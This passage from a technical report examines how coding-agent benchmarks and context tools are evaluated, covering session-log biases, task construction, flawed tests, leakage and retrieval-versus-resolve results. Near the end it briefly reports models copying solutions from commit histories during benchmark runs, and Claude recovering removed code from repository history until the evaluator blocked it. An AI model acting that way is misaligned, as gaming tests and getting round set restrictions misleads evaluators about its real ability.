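Public logs come mainly from volunteers. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions are from the repository of Entire, which makes the recording tool. Two-thirds of the repositories that Tang and colleagues studied had a single contributor, and the median repository had 15 commits over four active days. Developers at a company with a large, old codebase may need explanations much more than developers on these projects do.

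Volunteers' logs can also omit failures. Entire publishes a session only if the developer commits the work, so sessions that ended with the developer giving up can be missing. *SWE-chat* reports an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100 for recorded sessions, but estimates that the average would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were abandoned, missing from the logs and deserving of a zero. The recorded mix of requests would also be skewed if developers abandon some kinds of work more often than others. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which combines sessions from SpecStory and SWE-chat, adds that logs do not show when developers silently work around a problem.

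A company's own traffic avoids the volunteer problem, but it covers only the people who chose that product, and a few of them can account for most of it. Cursor reports that the most engaged 10% of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Suppose one developer sends 900 messages and asks for an explanation in 2% of them, while nine others send 20 messages each and ask for one in 15%. Requests for explanations make up 4.2% of all messages, but the average share per developer is 13.7%. The first figure is suitable for estimating the effect on the total workload, and the second for estimating what a typical developer would notice.

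The choice of which messages to count has a similar effect. In Tang and colleagues' data, requests to build something new made up 15.9% of opening messages but 4.0% of later ones. LeadDev describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago in which nearly two-thirds of first messages to Cursor's agent asked it to implement code. That figure is not comparable with shares of all messages, which include many short corrections and replies. Message counts also don't measure the amount of work requested, since "continue" counts as much as a request to replace a database.

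Some messages recorded as the user's do not come from the user. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,589 opening requests in SWE-chat that asked for new code or debugging, and removed 871 of them (55%), mostly because an agent had written the text or another tool had added its own text around the request. Claude Code's planning mode produced 523 of those removed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also place some of their own instructions in messages marked as the user's. Anyone who calculates weights from logs should read a sample of the messages first.

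The mix also changes quickly. Between SWE-chat's releases in April and September 2026, the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to more than half in recent months. Developers who hand over more of the coding may ask for different things, so a set of weights should include the date of its data.

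Requests that developers don't make because they expect the agent to fail are the hardest to account for. A developer who twice gets a wrong answer to "what will break if I change this?" may stop asking. The question will then appear less often in the logs and get a low weight, so a tool that finally answers it well will seem to have little value. Logs collected before models improve can similarly understate later demand. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that better AI increased demand for AI among developers at 500 companies that use Cursor.

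Usage data from before a tool's introduction can show how the tool affects existing work, but not what new work it makes worthwhile. To find requests missing from this data, a team can ask its developers what they have given up asking the agent to do. It can also give the tool to a randomly chosen half of them for several weeks and compare what the two halves ask for.

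## Building test tasks from real sessions and past issues

Evaluators can build a test from past issues and recorded sessions instead of writing questions. These tasks come from work developers have already done, so nobody invented them to suit a context tool. But evaluators still have to select the work, word the request and decide which results count as correct, and each of these steps can make the test less realistic or less fair.

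### Short requests and detailed issues

A good GitHub issue describes a fault, explains how to reproduce it and says what should happen instead. A developer talking to an agent may write only "this crashes on empty input, fix it". *RealSWE*, by Kim, Gwon and colleagues, measured this difference by comparing 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. A language model sorted the contents of each bug report into five kinds of information: the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the fault, the user's environment, and anything else, such as links or dates. For feature requests, it used three: the feature, the motivation for it, and anything else.

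Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem or feature, sometimes with miscellaneous details, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. Developers wrote 87% of the real requests casually, while 94% of the benchmark statements were formal.

To find out whether this matters, the researchers varied the request but kept the repository, tests and required code change the same. They needed issues that contained every kind of information, so they could remove one kind at a time. Only 403 of the 1,229 qualified, and a quality check reduced these to 381. For each issue, a model labeled every sentence by the kind of information it contained, then rewrote the text casually without altering code, error messages or file paths. This produced a "family" of requests for each task.

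In the main test, seven models attempted all 381 tasks three times, using both the original statements and short requests in the proportions found in SWE-chat. Every model solved fewer tasks with the short requests, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points).

The ranking of the models also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about 2.5 times as much per task. But the two models scored within one point of each other in both tests. Kim, Gwon and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between them, while the average scores in their results table imply a shift of only 1.5 points. The evidence for a changed ranking is therefore weaker than the evidence for a general drop.

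A further test with four of the models separated the effects of style and information:

| Change to the request | Bug fixes | New features |
|---|---|---|
| Casual style, with all the information kept | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Miscellaneous details, environment and reproduction steps removed | −1.8 | not applicable |
| Desired behaviour removed | −8.0 | not applicable |
| Motivation removed | not applicable | −3.4 |

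The figures are average changes in the resolve rate, in percentage points. Removing the desired behaviour significantly lowered the resolve rate of all four models, while removing the motivation had a significant effect on only one. Just 5% of real requests include either.

Part of this loss may come from the tests rather than the agents. Suppose an issue states that a function should return an empty list for empty input, while the short request mentions only a crash. An agent could reasonably make the function report a clear error, but this fix would fail tests that check for the list. A real developer could correct this with one more message, which the experiment didn't allow. It also didn't include the strongest models available at the time.

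An earlier project, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, had the same basic idea and rewrote benchmark issues using patterns from real conversations between developers and agents. Kim, Gwon and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of each request at once, so a change in score could come from the style, the missing information or both. The JetBrains researchers address a different question by splitting an issue into three messages, which changes when the agent receives the information.

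Short requests could increase or reduce the effect of a context tool. An agent with fewer clues has to search more, so the tool has more chances to help. But a short request may also leave out what behaviour the developer wants, and a map of the repository doesn't contain that information. Evaluators can test this for their own tool by running a detailed and a short version of each task, both with and without the tool.

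### Turning a recorded session into a task

Rewriting an issue changes its wording, but the work still comes from public bug reports and merged changes. Recorded sessions provide both the work and the wording. To make a task from a session, evaluators need the repository as it was before the session, an environment where the code runs, the developer's request and a way to check the result.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a button that exports a table as a file. The agent adds it, the developer says "leave out the hidden columns", and the agent corrects the code before the developer commits it. A test task built from this session starts from the last commit before it. The agent under test receives the developer's first message, and the evaluators have to decide how and when to tell it about the hidden columns.

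Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, handle this with a simulated user. They built their tasks in three steps:

1. **Fixed rules remove unsuitable sessions.** A session must have several messages from the user, edits or other concrete actions by the agent, and enough information to identify a public, reasonably mature repository. The rules also exclude sessions in which the user wrote most of the final change.
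2. **A language model checks whether the work can be repeated locally.** It reads a summary of the session and rejects work whose main result depends on something outside the repository, such as a deployment, a private password or the state of a live service.
3. **An agent builds the task in an isolated environment.** It downloads the repository at the right commit, finds the commands for installing and testing the software, writes checks and prepares instructions for the simulated user.

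Very few sessions survive all three steps:

| Source | Sessions | Tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataClaw (contributed by its community) | 2,228 | 29 | 1.3% |
| Pi-staging (29 collections of sessions) | 2,397 | 23 | 1.0% |
| Hyperswitch (work on payment software) | 784 | 9 | 1.1% |
| SWE-chat | 5,851 | 48 | 0.8% |
| Total | 11,260 | 109 | 1.0% |

During a test, a language model plays the user. After each of the agent's turns, the model checks what the agent did and either sends nothing or sends a message, such as a question, a change of direction or a new requirement. In the invented example, the model would mention the hidden columns only if the agent had exported them.

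Another model then scores the final code against a weighted list of goals. Wu and colleagues fix the list before any agent attempts the task, so nobody can tailor it to a particular solution. If exporting the table has a weight of 0.7 and leaving out the hidden columns has a weight of 0.3, an agent that manages only the export scores 0.7. They use the list rather than relying on tests alone because fixed tests can fail code over incidental details or miss requirements that the user added later. They also count how often the simulated user had to correct the agent. Stronger agents generally scored higher and needed fewer corrections.

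### Joining sessions that belong together

A developer may plan a feature in one conversation with an agent and build it in another, or ask an unrelated question in a second window while the agent is working. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* introduced SessionFarmer in November 2026, which first works out which conversations produced which code.

SessionFarmer starts with recordings from Entire, the tool behind SWE-chat, which lists the open sessions each time a developer commits code. It links two neighbouring commits if they are on the same branch, at most 24 hours apart and have a session in common. A language model then reads each session next to the code changes and keeps the session only if it can identify specific messages or edits that led to those changes. SessionFarmer then divides the remaining commits into "work episodes", each with a single goal.

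An episode must change between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, not counting tests. SessionFarmer discards episodes that change only documentation or that depend on outside credentials or special hardware. It also requires repeated runs of the language model to group the same sessions and commits together.

A separate agent reads all the relevant conversations and writes one complete statement of what the developer wanted by the end, citing the message behind each requirement. The agent under test works from this statement and never talks to a real or simulated user. In 87.6% of the tasks, the statement includes requirements that the developer added, clarified or changed after the opening message. About 14% of the tasks draw on more than one session.

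The original code changes did not touch any test files in 57.9% of cases, so SessionFarmer has to produce its own tests. To refine them, it deliberately breaks the correct solution to check that the tests fail, and it has an agent that has not seen the solution attempt the task, which can reveal tests that reject valid alternatives. Refinement raised the tests' accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect changes, by 7 to 9 percentage points.

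The resulting public benchmark, CropChat, has 242 tasks from 61 repositories in 14 programming languages. The best of 12 combinations of model and agent software solved 39.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. Changing the agent software while keeping the same model changed the score by up to 8.4 points. When the same combination attempted the same task three times, the outcomes differed in 22.8% of cases, so anyone testing a context tool on these tasks needs repeated runs.

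SessionFarmer also describes a private set built from a company's records. The engineers who had written the code reviewed this set and approved more than 94% of the episodes, statements and quality criteria they checked. This is good evidence that the method can recover what developers wanted, at least when a company records its work thoroughly.

SWE-Together keeps the conversation from the original session but needs a simulated user, who may behave differently from the real one. SessionFarmer doesn't simulate a user, but its agent receives a complete specification that the original agent never had. Such a specification is less realistic than the short requests in *RealSWE*, though it makes the tests fairer.

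### What the filters remove

Both methods need a repository state that evaluators can restore and an outcome that they can check. These requirements exclude several kinds of ordinary work:

- **Questions.** A developer who asks how payments are retried and reads the answer has changed no code. SWE-Together's rules remove such sessions as discussion or read-only exploration, and SessionFarmer has no commit from which to build a task.
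- **Planning.** A design discussion survives only if it led to code, and then only as a source of requirements for that code.
- **Operations.** Managing pull requests, sorting issues and deploying software all depend on systems outside the repository.
- **Small edits.** SessionFarmer's minimum of 100 lines excludes most quick fixes.
- **Abandoned work.** If the developer gave up, there is usually no final version to show what a correct result would have been.

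Losing questions matters most to someone testing a context tool, because question suites are best at covering requests to explain code. The discarded sessions can still supply real questions for such a suite.

Removing abandoned work can also hide a tool's main benefit. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 developer requests, and a context tool would let it complete 10 more. If evaluators build tasks only from the 60 completed requests, they will leave out those 10, and an agent that repeats its earlier successes will show no improvement with the tool.

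The tasks are still hard despite this selection. The best setup on CropChat failed about six in ten, so a tool has plenty of room to improve the results. The agents had to finish without the developer's help and pass tests that did not exist during the original session. But both collections leave out requests that the developer and the original agent couldn't complete together.

### Replaying messages to a different agent

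Evaluators who keep the conversation cannot simply replay the developer's recorded messages to a new agent. Suppose the original agent committed its code too early and the developer wrote "don't commit yet". If the new agent has not committed anything, that message makes no sense. It may also warn the agent about a mistake it would otherwise have made later.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addresses this by recording the developer's reasons as well as the messages. Language models turn each session into a list of what the developer wanted, with the criteria for accepting each item and the conditions under which the developer raised it. For example, "Add a test" may apply only once the feature works. After every turn by the new agent, the simulated user checks the list and writes a message about whatever applies then.

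The researchers tested this on 89 sessions, 65 of them from SWE-Together. They first had several simulators predict the real user's next message, and a model rated how similar each prediction was to the real message on a scale from 0 to 100. SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2 and SWE-Together's simulator scored 51.3, so neither closely matched what real users wrote.

A second test checked whether the simulators reacted to what the agent did. The researchers identified actions to which the real user had objected, then told one agent to repeat them and another to avoid them. A realistic user should have less to complain about with the second agent. Each replay received the score

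share of goals met × (messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

where the counts leave out the opening request. With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the mistakes won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. With SWE-Together's simulator, it won 55.6%, which is not clearly different from the 50% expected by chance. SWE-Together's simulator had often run out of suitable messages. In 96.1% of its replays, it accepted what the agent had done or told it to continue at least once without giving any direction. SWE-WhatIf did so in only 5.6% of its replays, but it had other faults. In about half of its replays, it asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

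Two agents can also get the same score despite important differences in performance. If the real user sent three messages, an agent that meets every goal after one simulated message scores 1 × 4/2 = 2. An agent that meets only half of the goals with no simulated messages scores 0.5 × 4/1, which is also 2. Evaluators should therefore report the share of goals met and the number of messages separately.

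A simulated user also complicates comparisons of an agent with and without a context tool. If the tool changes what the agent does, the simulated user will send different messages, so the two conditions no longer have identical inputs. This is realistic, but it adds variation. Also, if the simulated user passively accepts the agent's mistakes, a tool that prevents them will not reduce the number of corrections.

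Replays can still be informative for a particular group of developers. Kim, Wu and Kim showed 16 developers replays of their own sessions with three agents. Fourteen changed their ranking of the agents, and ten changed their first choice.

### Flawed tests in past issues

Past issues usually come with tests that the project's developers wrote, while sessions often lack such tests. OpenAI's audits of two well-known benchmarks show that these tests can be poor measures of an agent's work.

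OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These were the ones that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team verified any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

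- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asks for a program to show Python type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task did not request. One original change had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
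- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI deliberately reviewed tasks that were difficult for a model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not review may include more of them.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks after examining their instructions, tests and models' attempts. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, reading the task description, tests and reference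 solution before the automated analysis.

The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so any broken tasks the filter missed would raise the figure.

Models can pass some broken tasks. Frontier models had already reached 80.3% on this benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must be passing at least a third of those. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. In others, a model may guess or remember the details that the task leaves out.

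OpenAI's explanation is that developers wrote the issues and tests to collaborate, not to evaluate outsiders. Maintainers and contributors often settle the details in a long discussion. The tests then check for the specific change they agreed on, even though another might have solved the problem equally well.

Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 code changes that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of them. The leading agent's resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Some of those rejections could be unfair if the added tests also require details that the tasks don't state, but a change of this size makes small differences between agents hard to trust.

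Flawed tests that affect results equally with and without a context tool make the tool's effect look smaller, as scoring errors in a question suite do. For example, the tool cannot help an agent find a function name that exists only in the hidden tests.

### How common unstated requirements are

Two later studies searched the same benchmarks for tests that require more than the task states. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a panel of language models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but rated the problem as significant in only 8% of the Verified tasks and 16% of the Pro tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 141 tasks in the Pro benchmark had tests that depended on unstated behaviour, names or files. Engineers fixed 119 of these tasks, in one case by adding to the instructions that the program should remove the suffix `.app`,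 and discarded the other 22.

One fix is to tell the agent what the tests require, but too much detail gives away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested how much to disclose. Its method looks for new names that the solution defines and the tests use, or the reverse. An agent cannot learn these names from the issue or the existing code, and fails if it guesses wrong. In one comparison on 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, half had at least one such name.

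On 68 of the benchmark's tasks with such names, the researchers compared task descriptions without any hints and descriptions that also gave each name, its type, its location and the way to call it:

| Model | Failed without hints | Failed with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.1% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 97.1% | 85.3% |

All three models improved, but each attempted every task only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 42.6% of the tasks when it received longer hints that included all the same details. The extra information should not have made it fail 11 more tasks, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

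In another test on the same 68 tasks, DeepSeek's resolve rate rose from 29.4% to 72.1% when the hints also described how the solution should behave. A model that had seen the reference solution wrote those descriptions, which may have clarified the request but could also have done some of the agent's work. With the same kinds of description in a different layout, DeepSeek resolved only 27.9% of the tasks, so the 72.1% result needs to be replicated.

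Replacing hidden names tests more directly whether agents guess or remember them. *ALIAS* (2026) did this with tasks that ask a model to describe a system in TLA+, a formal specification language. On 78 tasks, the grading required a name that the description never gave. Success fell from 11.3% to zero when the researchers replaced the expected names with random ones. Nobody could have guessed a random name, so the drop shows that the model's earlier successes depended on names it had guessed or memorized, not that it had become worse at writing specifications.

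### Leaked answers

Past issues and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen both in training. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and each reproduced details of some tasks or solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word.

This kind of memory is a particular problem for tests of context tools. An agent that remembers which file to change has little need for a tool that helps find it, so the tool's measured effect will be smaller than in a private repository that the model has never seen.

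Memory can also help a model pass flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not clearly request. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the name from the release notes of a later version. A model that has seen the answer can therefore outscore an equally capable model that has not.

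An agent may also find the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Evaluators should remove all commits made after the version that the agent receives, and build the context tool's index from that same version. An index of the finished code would contain the new function names and sometimes the fix itself, so the test would overstate how much the tool helps.

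### Choosing between the three sources

Written questions, past issues and recorded sessions differ in what evaluators can control and what can go wrong:

| | Written questions | Past issues | Recorded sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | High, including the freedom to favour the tool | Limited to work with a merged change and tests | Limited to work that passes the filters |
| Realism | Usually invented requests, with no code to change | Real work, but worded for other developers | Real work and wording, with simulated or merged replies |
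| Checkability | Easy for short factual answers, harder for explanations | Tests exist but may be too strict or too lenient | Evaluators often have to write new tests or criteria |
| Leakage | Low for new questions, although models may know the repository | High, because issues and fixes are public | High for published sessions, low for a company's own |

Written questions are the best choice for finding out why a tool helps, because the evaluator can control how they differ. For example, ten questions can differ only in how many dependencies the agent has to follow. Past issues rarely provide such a series, and sessions almost never do. But written questions can still be unclear. *TestJack* (2026) found missing requirements even in coding benchmarks whose authors had written and reviewed every prompt themselves. One prompt relied on whether a text panel was "following the end" of its contents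 but didn't define the phrase.

Past issues are easier to turn into complete coding tasks than sessions, since the tests already exist. Evaluators can make these tasks more trustworthy by checking each test against the task description and by writing a second correct solution to see whether it passes. The second solution is particularly useful if its author has not seen the original change, because it will expose function names and other choices from that change that the tests require.

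A team's own sessions are the closest match to its work and the least likely to have leaked. But if only about 1% of sessions become tasks, as in SWE-Together, a team would need around 5,000 sessions to get 50 tasks. A smaller team can start with a few sessions whose results its developers still remember well enough to check by hand.

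## Checking whether suite scores predict finished work

Most people who build a context tool want it to help agents change code better. A question suite is evidence that a tool does this only if better answers lead to better changes. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai assume this link when they treat structural questions as a stand-in for the "where should I look?" phase. Studies that test context tools on complete tasks provide a way to check the assumption.

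### From an answer to a correct change

Suppose a shop's software sometimes charges a customer twice when it retries a payment. To fix this, an agent has to find the retry code, use what it finds when it writes the change, and get the change right. A context tool mainly helps with finding the code, and many suites test little else.

The later steps can fail even when the agent finds the right code. The agent may open the right file but edit a different one, or edit the right function but misunderstand which payments count as failed, much as agents in the CABRA tests failed to recognise equivalent lines in front of them. The change may also pass the tests and still be unusable. METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues, but none of the changes METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks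 for Practice* (2026) also cites evidence that gains on one coding task may not carry over to related tasks.

If an agent finds the right code in a share F of tasks and completes the later steps in a share L of those, its resolve rate is F × L. A tool that raises F from 80% to 95% adds 7.5 points to the resolve rate when L is 50%, but only 3 points when L is 20%. Both gains would be smaller if the agent were less likely to finish the tasks in which it needed the tool to find the code.

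*Know Before Fix* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that answering questions about the code can improve an agent's changes. The study used 116 issue-derived tasks that Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple agent that works through shell commands, had failed. For each task, a language model that could see the issue and the hidden tests wrote the one question most relevant to the fix. Another model answered it using the files that the reference solution had changed. With the question and answer in its prompt, the agent solved 26 of the 116 tasks (22%).

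Some of those 26 successes may have other causes. The question writer had seen the tests, so a question could hint at the solution even without its answer. Lin and colleagues also don't mention giving the agent a second attempt without the answers, which would show how many tasks it would have solved by luck.

Five graduate students sorted all 116 questions by subject. Their percentages work out to 82 questions about how the code behaves, 21 about how to use an interface or follow the project's design, 9 about where code is or how modules fit together, and 4 about outside libraries and standards. A suite limited to where code is and how modules fit together would cover about one in thirteen of the questions that mattered most for these failed tasks.

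Lin and colleagues then built a system, ACQUIRE, that works without access to the tests or the solution. It writes two questions about each issue, explores the repository to answer them, and gives the answers to the agent before the repair starts. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this raised the resolve rate by 3.8 points with GPT-5-mini and by 4.4 points with DeepSeek-V3.2. Two other tools, which use code graphs to locate faults, lowered the rate by 0.6 and 3.2 points with GPT-5-mini but raised it by 2.4 and 2.3 points with DeepSeek-V3.2. These differences are small and come from single attempts, and the researchers were testing their own system against its competitors.

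### Finding the right code and resolving the task

*ContextBench* (February 2026) measures both how well agents find the relevant code and how well they fix the issue. It has 1,136 tasks based on issues from 66 repositories. For each task, experienced developers marked the code an agent needs to see. They checked most of these selections by having a model write several fixes from the marked code alone and seeing whether at least one passed the tests.

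The researchers tested five agents, all using GPT-5, on a subset of 500 tasks. File recall is the share of the necessary files that the agent retrieved. The F1 score for lines also falls when the agent retrieves unnecessary code.

| Agent | File recall | F1 score for lines | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 60.9% | 0.376 | 45.2% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 68.2% | 0.312 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 72.6% | 0.208 | 49.0% |
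| OpenHands | 73.3% | 0.130 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 71.7% | 0.231 | 51.2% |

Across these agents, the resolve rate has a correlation of +0.86 with file recall and −0.73 with the F1 score for lines. Better retrieval therefore appears to go with more solved tasks or with fewer, depending on the measure. With only five agents, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

In a second comparison, four models used the same simple agent. They ranked in the same order on file recall and on the share of tasks resolved, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (72.0% and 53.0%) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.7% and 36.4%). The researchers call retrieval quality a meaningful predictor of success. The comparison doesn't show that a better search tool would help a given model solve more tasks, because a stronger model is usually better at both searching and programming.

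*ContextBench* also measures how much of the code an agent found was missing from the code it listed as essential before submitting its change. This loss was 0.179 for GPT-5 and 0.196 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.431 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.435 for Devstral 2, the two models with the lowest resolve rates. Finding more code would not have helped in cases where the agent had already seen the right code and disregarded it.

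*SWE Context Bench* (2026) tested whether agents benefit from their experience of earlier, related tasks. Agents benefited when the reused material was short and correctly chosen. When they retrieved it freely, the gains were often small, and irrelevant material could lower performance.

### GitLab's knowledge graph

In September 2025, GitLab tested its own Knowledge Graph on 23 real issues from six repositories. *Preliminary Eval Results for GKG against SWE-Bench Lite*, by Usachenko, Doyon and colleagues, compares an agent with ordinary search tools, an agent with the Knowledge Graph instead, and an agent with both. All three used Claude Sonnet 4, had six minutes per issue and could not run code. The team ran each setup 11 times.

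Of the graph agent's 11 runs, three solved seven issues, six solved six and two solved five, an average of 6.1. It solved more issues on average than either of the other agents. It took about 20% less time than the agent with ordinary tools but used about 5% more tokens. GitLab's launch videos used figures from the best run, which solved seven of the 23 issues (30%), compared with an average of 26%.

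The agent with ordinary tools opened the file that needed changing in 99.2% of its attempts, and the graph agent did so in all of them. If the graph helped only by getting the agent to that file, the extra 0.8% of attempts would add about 0.2 points to the resolve rate. Usachenko and colleagues suggest instead that the graph gave the agent an overview of the surrounding code, so it looked for the root cause rather than patching the symptom. That is plausible for the two issues they examined. But the agents solved only eight issues between them, and four of those had the same success rate in all three setups, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from the other four.

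### Five maps on search and repair

Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, tested the same tools on a search task and on three tasks where the agent has to write code. They are university researchers and made their tools public. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of five repository maps or no map:

| Map | Right file among first ten guesses | SWE-bench Pro issues resolved | Security faults fixed | Tests that reproduce a bug |
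|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 49.0% | 28.9% | 44.7% |
| Syntax tree (what each file defines) | 75.7% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 45.3% |
| Call graph | 77.0% | 46.2% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| File dependencies | 75.7% | 49.4% | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Documentation search | 77.0% | 44.3% | 31.3% | 47.2% |
| All four combined | 82.9% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 47.8% |
| Number of tasks | 152 | 253 | 166 | 161 |

The search task, finding the files responsible for a bug in the Linux kernel, closely resembles a question suite. All five maps improved the results on it, and with the combined map the agent still solved every task it had solved without a map. The combined map raised the search score by 11.2 points but the score for resolving issues by only 1.6, which is within the noise. The largest gain on any coding task was 5.4 points, from the call graph on security faults. With the call graph, the agent fixed 18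 faults it had missed without a map and missed 9 it had fixed without one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight, even before accounting for the call graph being the best of five maps.

The researchers read the agents' logs to find out why the gains disappeared. On SWE-bench Pro, the five maps together turned 114 failures into successes and 124 successes into failures. In 100 of the 124 new failures, the agent found the right files but wrote a faulty change.

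On SWE-bench Pro, the agent used 17% to 26% fewer tokens and finished sooner with each of the maps. But when it wrote tests, every map increased both token use and time. An efficiency gain measured on questions may therefore also not carry over to other work.

Each agent attempted each task only once. The agents with maps also received instructions to use them, and on repair tasks they had to query the map before reading any files. The results therefore combine the effects of the map and the instructions.

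### CodeGraph in two agents

Hu and colleagues, university researchers who do not make CodeGraph, measured its effect on both cost and resolve rates. Their cost results resemble those of the independent test on Hono. They added CodeGraph to Claude Code with one model and to Mini-SWE-Agent with three, then ran all four combinations on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 87 from SWE-bench Pro.

In seven of the eight comparisons, random variation could explain the change in resolve rate. The exception was a gain of 5.3 points for Mini-SWE-Agent with Qwen-3.5 Plus on SWE-bench Verified. The same combination lost 3.5 points on SWE-bench Pro. Hu and colleagues used a one-sided 5% threshold, so if CodeGraph had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the eight would still show a gain up to about a third of the time.

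With CodeGraph, Claude Code made 84% fewer reads of code it had already retrieved on SWE-bench Verified, and 76% fewer on SWE-bench Pro. Yet its resolve rate changed by only −0.8 points on Verified and +1.9 points on Pro. A suite that scored how efficiently the agent retrieved code would have recorded a large improvement that made little or no difference to the finished work.

### Sourcegraph's CodeScaleBench

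In *CodeScaleBench*, Jarmak (2026) tested commercial code search tools from Sourcegraph, Jarmak's employer. The benchmark's 370 tasks are set in large codebases, and each task gets a score, or "reward", from 0 to 1. Of these, 150 cover a range of software development work, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and are mostly scored by checking the agent's changes. The other 220 are about an organisation's code, often across several repositories. In these, the agent writes its findings to an answer file, and a script compares them with another agent's solution.

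Claude Code ran with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both conditions. Without Sourcegraph's tools, it had all the source code on the local machine, while with them it had to fetch the code through Sourcegraph. Jarmak considers this a conservative test, because developers at large companies rarely have every relevant repository on one machine.

The average reward rose by 0.035. The post describes a larger gain on the organisation tasks, but its own totals are nearly equal, at 0.034 for those tasks and 0.036 for the others. The 95% interval for the software development tasks runs from −0.008 to +0.084, so the evidence for an effect on finished work is weak. The results for individual kinds of task vary much more:

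| Kind of task | Part | Tasks | Change in reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding code | Development | 10 | +0.115 | −0.04 to +0.31 |
| Refactoring | Development | 16 | +0.103 | −0.15 to +0.34 |
| Fixing bugs | Development | 26 | +0.099 | +0.02 to +0.20 |
| Adding features | Development | 23 | +0.013 | −0.11 to +0.16 |
| Debugging incidents | Organisation | 20 | +0.113 | +0.02 to +0.23 |
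| Security | Organisation | 24 | +0.106 | +0.03 to +0.21 |
| Onboarding and comprehension | Organisation | 28 | +0.008 | −0.05 to +0.08 |

Two groups of tasks test how well an agent understands code, and their gains are 0.115 and 0.008. Neither gain would safely predict the gain on features or bug fixes. Only bug fixing, incident debugging and organisation-level security, out of the benchmark's 20 kinds of task, have intervals that exclude zero, and about one of the 20 would do so by chance if the tools had no effect.

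The tools improved file retrieval much more than they improved task results. Average file recall was 33% without the tools and 56% with them, although the two averages cover different numbers of runs. Jarmak also checked whether the agent's reward rose on the tasks where it ranked relevant files higher. The rank correlation was +0.13, which is not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies about 120 pairs of runs, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.05 to +0.30. The correlation in the post does not support the claim on Sourcegraph's product page, *CodeScaleBench*, that retrieval quality "directly predicts task success".

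Jarmak also had to adjust the test several times. When the agent had the local code and only mild instructions about the tools, it never used them. With stronger instructions, it wasted whole runs on queries that could not succeed. Jarmak then removed the local code, but Claude recovered it from the repository's history until Jarmak blocked that too. The 0.035 figure applies to this final setup, where the agent had no local code, and not to installing the tools alongside existing code.

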